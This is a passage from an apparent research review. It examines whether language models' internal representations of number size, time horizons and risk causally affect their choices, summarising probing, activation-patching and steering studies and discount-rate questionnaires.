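The first check shows that the hidden states vary with size, but not that the probe found the same direction. Positions along both directions could follow size closely for these 26 numbers even if the directions were far apart. The random directions are better evidence that the layer 5 result is real. They help less with the weak result at layer 23, where the probe may have found a direction the model doesn't use. Cacioli did not test this by patching several alternative directions.

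### A direction that controls comparisons

In a more thorough experiment, Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026, *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*) found that a single direction can control how a model compares numbers. They asked Qwen2.5 7B for the larger of two two-digit numbers. They chose the direction for its effect on the answer rather than for how well it predicted size, and tested it on 400 examples not used in the search.

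The model might compare 60 and 10 in one run, and 3 and 10 in another. The researchers took the first number's value along the direction in the first run and inserted it into the second. If the direction controls the comparison, the model should then treat the first number as larger and answer "3". At layer 13 of 28, the model gave the expected answer in 94% of the test examples. Positions along this direction also tracked number size, although the researchers had not selected the direction for that.

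They avoided much of the problem with Cacioli's probe by using more data. With only 16 examples, their search found a direction that worked on all of them but on only 69% of new ones, so they used 128. A second search from a different starting point then found almost the same direction (a cosine of 0.99).

The numbers formed a curve in the hidden states, but this one straight direction through it was enough to change the model's answer. Hindupur and colleagues had to search for the direction because the main directions of variation, which are the easiest to see in a plot, had little effect on the answer there. They caution that they did not show the direction is necessary, so the model might still compare numbers correctly without it.

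### Information that does not reach the answer

Yuchi and colleagues tested seven open models on comparing numbers in mixed notation, and all seven did much worse than probes of their hidden states. The table gives the percentage of correct comparisons by a probe, by the original model, and by the model after two kinds of further training.

| Model | Probe | Model's answers | After ordinary training | After training with a probe |
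|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 95.6 | 57.8 | 86.7 | 89.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 97.4 | 64.2 | 84.1 | 95.2 |
| Llama 2 7B | 98.4 | 50.8 | 94.4 | 94.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94.8 | 55.1 | 96.4 | 95.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 96.4 | 50.0 | 95.7 | 99.3 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 93.5 | 53.4 | 87.8 | 90.3 |
| Qwen3 8B | 98.9 | 70.0 | 96.2 | 99.0 |

Probes of Llama 2's hidden states were among the best at recovering the comparison between two numbers, but the model's own answers were nearly the worst. It almost always named the second number, apparently because the correct answer came second in the prompt's only example. When the researchers swapped the numbers in that example, it almost always named the first.

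Training on 8,000 such comparisons closed most of the gap, raising average accuracy from 57% to 92%. The last column shows results when the researchers also adjusted the models so that a probe at a late layer could identify the larger number more easily. This raised the average to 95%, although Llama 3.1 did slightly worse. The researchers interpret the gain as evidence that better internal representations cause better answers.

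That interpretation is plausible but unproven, because the extra training also changed earlier layers and could have improved the answers in some other way. Yuchi and colleagues note that they did not alter the representations while the model was answering.

The accuracy of probes in the first three layers correlated strongly with the accuracy of the models' answers, even though these probes were much less accurate than those in later layers. This fits Cacioli's finding that early layers matter more, but it is only a correlation across seven models.

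### A readable direction and a bet

The closest parallel to money and the future is an experiment on gambling. Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, studied the realisation effect, people's tendency to take more risk after a loss that is still open than after one that is settled. They gave Gemma 3 4B pairs of prompts that differed in whether a gain or loss was open or settled, then subtracted the average hidden state for open outcomes from the average for settled ones. The resulting direction also separated the two in new prompts.

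The direction was no longer a statistically significant predictor of the model's bets once the researchers controlled for other features of the prompts, such as the subject and the amount. The bets could range from 1 to 1,000 Swiss francs. Before these controls, an increase of one standard deviation along the direction was associated with a bet 84 francs higher. With them, the difference shrank to 5 francs.

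Walsh and Barkett then added the direction to the hidden states, a method known as steering. The average bet rose slightly, by 7 to 15 francs, whether they pushed towards "settled" or towards "open", and the median change was always zero. If the direction controlled risk-taking, the two pushes should have had opposite effects.

The steering was too weak to show that the model's bets don't depend on whether a loss is settled. Even when the model was asked directly whether the loss was settled, a strong push towards "settled" raised the share of prompts it labelled that way only from 14% to 20%, and a mistake in the prompts makes these figures less reliable. A push with so little effect on the label was unlikely to have much effect on the bets. A patching experiment that finds no effect is more informative when the same shift clearly changes some other answer.

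### Consequences for money and the future

Even if $5,000 lies closer to "later" than $50 does at layer 23 of a chat model, the model's choice may depend on an earlier layer or on a different direction at the same layer. Searching all the layers for the strongest association would not show which layer or direction affects the choice, because in Llama the geometry of size was clearest where shifting it had the least effect on the model's judgements.

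One model's geometry is even weaker evidence about another model's choices. Llama, Mistral and Qwen all spaced numbers logarithmically, but their Weber fractions ranged from 0.18 to 0.53. If models with similar geometry can compare numbers so differently, we can't infer much about a chat model's patience from an embedding model that places large sums near the future.

There is also more initial reason to expect a model to use number size than semantic proximity. A model cannot reliably identify the larger of two numbers without using their size in some form, but it can choose between $500 now and $550 in a year by comparing the 10% gain with an interest rate, without using how close in meaning either sum is to the future.

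Even if a model chose the later option more often when the sums lay closer to the future in its hidden states, this would not show that the closeness caused the choice. Other features of the sums could produce the correlation, much as other features of the prompts accounted for most of the 84-franc difference in Gemma's bets.

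## Whether changing a model's time representations changes its choices

In the experiments on number size, researchers changed a hidden state and checked whether the model's comparison changed to match. A choice between money now and money later has no right answer, so a similar experiment has to check whether the model becomes more or less willing to wait. Four other studies have changed hidden states to alter models' preferences about time, risk or sharing money. None of them changed how close an amount of money is to the future in the model's representations, so they can't directly test the last link of the proximity hypothesis. But they provide evidence on whether pushing hidden states towards the future makes a model favour later options, and on whether the meanings of words alone can change a decision.

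### Where a chat model processes time horizons

Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, studied Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a chat model with 36 layers that answers without reasoning first. They used three sets of prompts:

- **Short choices between a near-term and a long-term aim.** In 500 pairs the options mention time, such as products to ship this quarter or technologies that matter in 20 years. In another 500 they only imply it, such as firefighting or building a culture.
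- **Investment choices.** The 4,588 prompts offer pairs such as $20,000 in six months or $500,000 in ten years. Most also state a time horizon, from one second to five centuries, and tell the model to pick the option with the greatest benefit for that horizon.
- **Goals to classify.** The model says whether a goal is short-term or long-term, for example cooking dinner for the family or becoming a top chef.

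They first trained a probe at each layer to distinguish near-term from long-term options in the pairs that only imply time. Accuracy on held-out options rose from about 80% at layer 0 to over 95% at layer 17 and 99.2% at layer 26. The layer 26 probe also worked on the options that mention time. However, the probes classify the text of each option, so they don't indicate which option the model prefers.

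Activation patching provides causal evidence. The researchers took 71 pairs of investment prompts and copied parts of the hidden states from one run into the other. They measured the result as

recovery = (y_patched − y_B) / (y_A − y_B)

where y is the model's score for one option minus its score for the other. If y is 4 for prompt A and −4 for prompt B, and copying one component from A into B's run raises y from −4 to −2, the recovery is 0.25. Copying in the opposite direction measures disruption, the share of the difference that the change destroys.

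Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. The attention part of layer 24 had the largest effect, with a disruption of about 0.56, followed by the attention part of layer 21 and the feed-forward parts of layers 35 and 31. A method that takes less computation, using gradients to estimate what patching would do, also gave high estimates for attention around layer 24. On the short choices, however, it attributed no more than about 1% of the effect to any single component.

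Rios-Sialer and colleagues conclude that their methods converge on layers 17 to 35, but that range includes 19 of the model's 36 layers, so agreement on it alone is not very informative. The methods also agree more specifically on layer 24, but this layer had the largest effect when the model classified goals too, which involves no preference. That layer may help the model settle on any kind of answer, and the researchers accept that the two tasks may share only this final step. They also found that probes at layers 19 to 31 detected errors in chains of arithmetic with about 95% accuracy, so these layers are not specific to time.

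Most of the patching evidence is about deadlines rather than patience, because 61 of the 71 prompt pairs stated a time horizon in at least one prompt, which an ordinary intertemporal choice does not. In the ten pairs without one, the effect of attention was concentrated at layers 21 and 22, and the feed-forward parts had little effect.

The results may also differ in larger models. Across nine Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights, attention mattered most about 60–70% of the way through the layers. But the highest recovery from a single layer's attention fell from around 0.9 in the smallest models to between 0.18 and 0.30 in those with at least four billion weights. The figures for the smallest models are unreliable because some barely distinguished the two prompts.

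### From a time horizon to a preference

The researchers applied PCA to the model's hidden states for the investment prompts. The time horizons lay in order from seconds to centuries, along what looked like a curve. Short horizons lay at one end of this order at some tokens in the prompt and at the opposite end at others. A direction measured at one token could therefore have the opposite meaning at another, so measuring how close an amount lies to the future at a single token could be misleading.

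The ordering of hidden states by time horizon became stable at the end of the user's turn. Four tokens separate the prompt from the model's answer: a marker closing the user's turn, a line break, a marker opening the next turn, and the word "assistant". At the first token, the hidden states were ordered by horizon, but prompts that led to near-term choices overlapped with those that led to long-term ones. By the word "assistant", the two kinds of prompt formed separate groups. The attention outputs changed similarly over these tokens, so the researchers conclude that attention converts the horizon there into a preference for either the near-term or the long-term option.

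This account is plausible but rests mainly on plots, without formal tests of how well the groups separate. It also doesn't easily explain why the groups were already separate in early layers at the word "assistant", since the researchers place the conversion in layers 18 to 24. The model is unlikely to have made its choice so early, so the early separation may reflect something in the prompt that predicts the choice, such as the horizon itself.

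### Steering towards the long term

A steering vector tests whether a direction influences the output. Rios-Sialer and colleagues built and used theirs in four steps:

1. They recorded the hidden state at the last token of each near-term and long-term option.
2. They trained the probes on these hidden states and took the direction learned at layer 26, v.
3. While the model processed a new prompt, they replaced the hidden state h at one layer with h + αv. A positive strength α pushes towards the long term and a negative one towards the near term.
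4. They compared the model's output with its output when they added nothing.

For example, if h is (2, 1), v is (0.6, 0.8) and α is 5, the new hidden state is (5, 5).

The first step was critical. In an earlier version, they recorded the hidden state at the line break after each option. The best probe was still about 93% accurate, but they describe the resulting steering vector as essentially noise.

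The steering vector was tested on 20 held-out choices. The score S is the log-probability of the long-term option minus the log-probability of the near-term one, averaged over the choices. Without steering, S was 0.17, which corresponds to choosing the long-term option about 54% of the time if those are the only two options. Steering at layer 22 with a strength of 50 raised S to 1.39, or about 80%, which multiplied the odds of the long-term option by about 3.4 (e^1.22).

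| Layer | S at strength 20 | S at strength 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | 0.72 | 1.30 |
| 20 | 0.69 | 1.27 |
| 21 | 0.72 | 1.39 |
| 22 | 0.68 | 1.39 |
| 23 | 0.56 | 1.14 |
| 24 | 0.51 | 1.01 |
| 25 | 0.46 | 0.87 |
| 26 | 0.40 | not tested |
| 27 | 0.35 | not tested |

The vector worked best at layers 19 to 22, although the probe was most accurate at layer 26. The researchers suggest that the model is still forming its preference in the earlier layers and has finished by layer 26, where the preference is easy to read but hard to change. Cacioli likewise found that shifting the representation of number size had more effect in an early layer.

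The table doesn't show that layers 19 to 22 are special, because the researchers didn't steer any layer before 19. At a strength of 20, layer 19 did as well as any other, so earlier layers might work equally well. As in Cacioli's experiments, the push may also have been relatively weaker in the later layers.

At a strength of 60, the model's output became incoherent. One explanation the researchers offer is that a straight push eventually leaves the curve along which the model represents time. The pushes were also large compared with the average difference between the hidden states of long-term and near-term options, which appears to have been about 30 in length. If v has length 1, as the paper's notation suggests, a strength of 50 moves the hidden state about 1.65 times that far. A sum of money that lay slightly closer to the future would presumably cause a much smaller shift. At a strength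 of 1, S rose only from 0.17 to about 0.20.

The researchers also steered the model's answers to 13 open questions, such as what a team facing a major organisational challenge should focus on. Without steering, one answer recommended clear communication. Steering towards the long term produced advice about resilience and shared purpose, while steering towards the near term produced advice about immediate communication and deadlines. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated the answers from −10 (near-term) to 10 (long-term). At layer 22 and a strength of 50, long-term steering raised the average rating by 2.2 and near-term steering lowered it by 4.0. At layer 26, the average rose by 1.0 and fell by 0.1, respectively.

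The two pushes had opposite effects, so general disturbance is an unlikely explanation, even though the results include no random direction for comparison. The ratings are less reliable, because nobody checked them against human judgements and the instructions told Claude to look for words about time.

A bigger problem with treating the result as a change in patience is that the model may have shifted towards a topic without changing how much it values a delayed reward. The probe learned to distinguish near-term from long-term text, and adding its direction makes the model favour long-term text. The options in the test choices were also near-term and long-term texts. A clearer test would add the same direction while the model chooses between sums of money at different dates.

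Even so, the result gives some support to the prompt rule, which assumes that a model leans towards the later option when the whole prompt lies closer to the future. Adding a long-term direction shifted choices towards long-term options, at least when these were described in words. The experiment did not test whether a large sum moves the hidden states in that direction.

### Discount rates in a questionnaire

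Rios-Sialer and colleagues also measured discounting without changing any hidden states. They gave models a standard questionnaire of 27 choices between a smaller sum today and a larger one later, and estimated the hyperbolic discount rate k that fitted the most answers. The rate was 0.0025 a day for Qwen3 4B and 0.0016 for Qwen3 8B, Claude and Gemini, compared with 0.013 for people in the questionnaire's original study. $100 due in 30 days is worth about $93 now at a rate of 0.0025, and about $72 at 0.013.

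A second method gave very different results. For each question, the researchers fixed the immediate sum and the delay, then searched for the later sum at which the model switched from taking the money now to waiting. They searched up to 20 times the immediate sum.

| Model | k from the questionnaire | Switch points found, out of 27 | Median k at the switch points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 0.0025 | 26 | 0.018 |
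| Qwen3 4B, reasoning step by step | not reported | 10 | 0.037 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.0016 | 8 | 0.057 |
| Qwen3 8B, reasoning step by step | not reported | 12 | 0.046 |

By this measure, the models were less patient than people. The medians exclude questions without a switch point, so they may not represent all of a model's answers. Whether models discount less steeply than people therefore depends on the method.

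Step-by-step reasoning had opposite effects in the two models. It often led the 4B model to take the immediate money, however large the later amount. The model turned down $620 in a week for $31 today, citing immediate needs and opportunities. In the 8B model, reasoning increased the number of switch points. The 8B model was most strikingly patient when the researchers told it to answer as a person with a heroin addiction. Reasoning step by step, it chose to wait in 22 of the 27 original questions and explained that waiting would support its recovery. In one case, it chose $54 in 117 days over $54 today.

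The 4B model used many words for the present, such as "immediate", in its reasoning, and it usually chose the money now. The prompt rule predicts this, but the model also argued for taking the money now, and those arguments could explain the choice. Sometimes its answer went against both the words and the arguments. In the heroin condition, it rejected $924 in 160 days for $47 today, then accepted $925. Its reasoning favoured the $47 in nearly identical terms both times, so the words about the present did not determine the second answer.

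### Reward size in the investment task

Rios-Sialer and colleagues gave 30 models an investment task with a choice between $20,000 in six months and a larger sum in ten years, which they set at $100,000, $300,000 or $500,000. The table shows how often four of the models chose the later option when the prompt stated no time horizon.

| Model | $100,000 | $300,000 | $500,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | 93.8% | 100% | 93.8% |
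| Qwen3 4B | 96.9% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81.2% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4 | 62.5% | 100% | 100% |

The size of the reward had almost no effect on the two Qwen models' choices, but this is not evidence against a magnitude effect. Both models already chose the later option nearly every time at $100,000, so a larger reward could hardly make them choose it more often.

Raising only the later sum makes waiting a better deal at any discount rate, so the increases for GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 are not evidence for a magnitude effect either. A proper test would scale both sums together, for example by comparing a choice between $200 sooner and $1,000 later with a choice between $20,000 sooner and $100,000 later.

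Reward size also made little difference to Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507's choices when the prompt stated a horizon of one, two or five years. Only the six-month option pays out within those horizons, yet the model chose the ten-year option 47–53% of the time. It mostly picked whichever option came first. When the researchers swapped the order, it chose the same option in at most 6% of cases. Such a strong order effect would make any effect of reward size hard to detect.

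Comparing the two tasks hints that Qwen3 4B is more patient when the stakes are higher. At its questionnaire discount rate of 0.0025 a day, $100,000 in ten years is worth about $9,900 now, and $20,000 in six months about $13,700. That rate predicts that the model would take the $20,000, but it chose the $100,000 in 96.9% of cases. The questionnaire's sums were far smaller, so a magnitude effect could explain the difference. But its delays were also much shorter, and the investment prompts asked the model to plan for a household, either of which could also explain the difference.

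### Risk words and risky choices

The closest test of whether word meaning alone can change a decision is about risk. *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* (Zhu, Yan and Griffiths, 2025) compared three steering vectors in Gemma 2 9B.

They built the first vector from the model's hidden states for 20 words related to risk, such as "danger" and "gamble", and 19 related to safety, such as "shelter" and "guarantee". The vector was the average difference between the two groups, so it depended only on how the model represented those words.

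The other two vectors came from the model's own decisions about gambles with prizes of $0, $50 and $100. For one, the researchers asked how much the model would pay to play each gamble. For the other, they had it make 3,000 choices between pairs of gambles. The chosen gamble stayed for the next round, and a random new one replaced the loser. The method assumes that the model chooses a new gamble z′ over the current gamble z with probability

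π(z′) / (π(z) + π(z′))

where π measures how much it favours each gamble. If it favours one three times as much as the other, it should pick that one 75% of the time. Over many rounds, the gambles it favours appear more often among the winners, which gives an estimate of π. For each method, the researchers then fitted a regression that predicted the model's preferences from its hidden states, and used the weights as the steering vector.

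All three vectors were tested on four choices, such as one between an 80% chance of $4,000 and a certain $3,000. The vector built from words had little effect. Pushing the model one way along either of the two vectors fitted to decisions made it take more risks, and pushing it the other way made it take fewer.

The word vector did better when the model rated how risky 150 activities were, such as bungee jumping or cheating in an exam. The vector fitted to the 3,000 choices had the largest effect, but the word vector had more effect than the vector fitted to prices when the researchers pushed the model in the negative direction. In the smaller Gemma 2 2B, the word vector had more effect than the price vector in both directions. That model always took the risky option in the four gambles, so the gambles could not show whether any vector changed its choices.

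A direction based on meaning may therefore change a model's descriptions more easily than its choices. For example, moving the representation of a sum of money towards "later" could make the model describe a payment as further away without making it more likely to choose to wait, which would count against the proximity hypothesis.

The comparison was somewhat biased against the word vector. Zhu and colleagues recorded the model's hidden states for isolated words, which may differ from its hidden states when it reads about a gamble. They fitted the other two vectors to decisions about gambles, which are much closer to the test. Their word lists also mixed risk with other meanings. "Loss" was a risk word and "gain" a safety word, although two of the test choices involved gains and two involved losses. A vector built from better-chosen words in full sentences might have had more effect.

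These differences may explain why the time vector in Qwen3 worked better. Like the risk words, it drew on the meaning of text, but the researchers built it from full options and tested it on options that differed in that same meaning. The risk words instead had to influence a choice between numbers, which is closer to what the proximity hypothesis requires.

### Patience can change through risk

Steering a model along a direction for risk can also change how much it discounts future rewards. In *Latent Neural Coupling of Risk and Time Preferences in LLMs*, Leng and Nguyen used contrasting prompts to train a probe for risk-averse and risk-seeking responses in several models. Pushing hidden states towards risk seeking lowered the discount rate, and pushing them towards risk aversion raised it. The same steering had only a weak effect on how selfishly the models divided money, and that effect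 varied between models. It is therefore unlikely that the steering simply disturbed every kind of choice.

The paper's full title says that this coupling "mirrors human biases", but its abstract reports that greater risk aversion goes with more patience in people, whereas pushing the models towards risk aversion reduced their patience. The abstract gives no effect sizes, so the strength of the coupling is unclear.

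Risk-seeking and patience may be coupled partly because a risk-seeking model gives less weight to the chance that a delayed payment never arrives. This complicates testing the proximity hypothesis by steering. If moving a model's representation of a large sum towards its representation of the future made the model more patient, the change might also have made the payment seem safer. Researchers would need to check whether the same change affected choices between gambles that involve no delay.

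A steering vector that works in one task may also fail in another. *What Do LLMs Want?* (Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve staff paper, tested open models with steering vectors, which it calls control vectors. In one task, a model divided a sum of money between itself and someone else. Most models offered close to an equal split, and the vectors reliably made them keep more.

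In the other task, a simulated job search, a model accepts a job offer or keeps looking for a better one. A more patient searcher holds out for higher pay, so the researchers could estimate a discount factor from the offers each model accepted. The models' choices were less consistent than in the first task, and steering was less effective. Cook and colleagues suggest that preferences in such multi-step tasks depend more on chance and on details of the context. So a vector that makes a model favour long-term plans in short written choices may not make it more patient about money.
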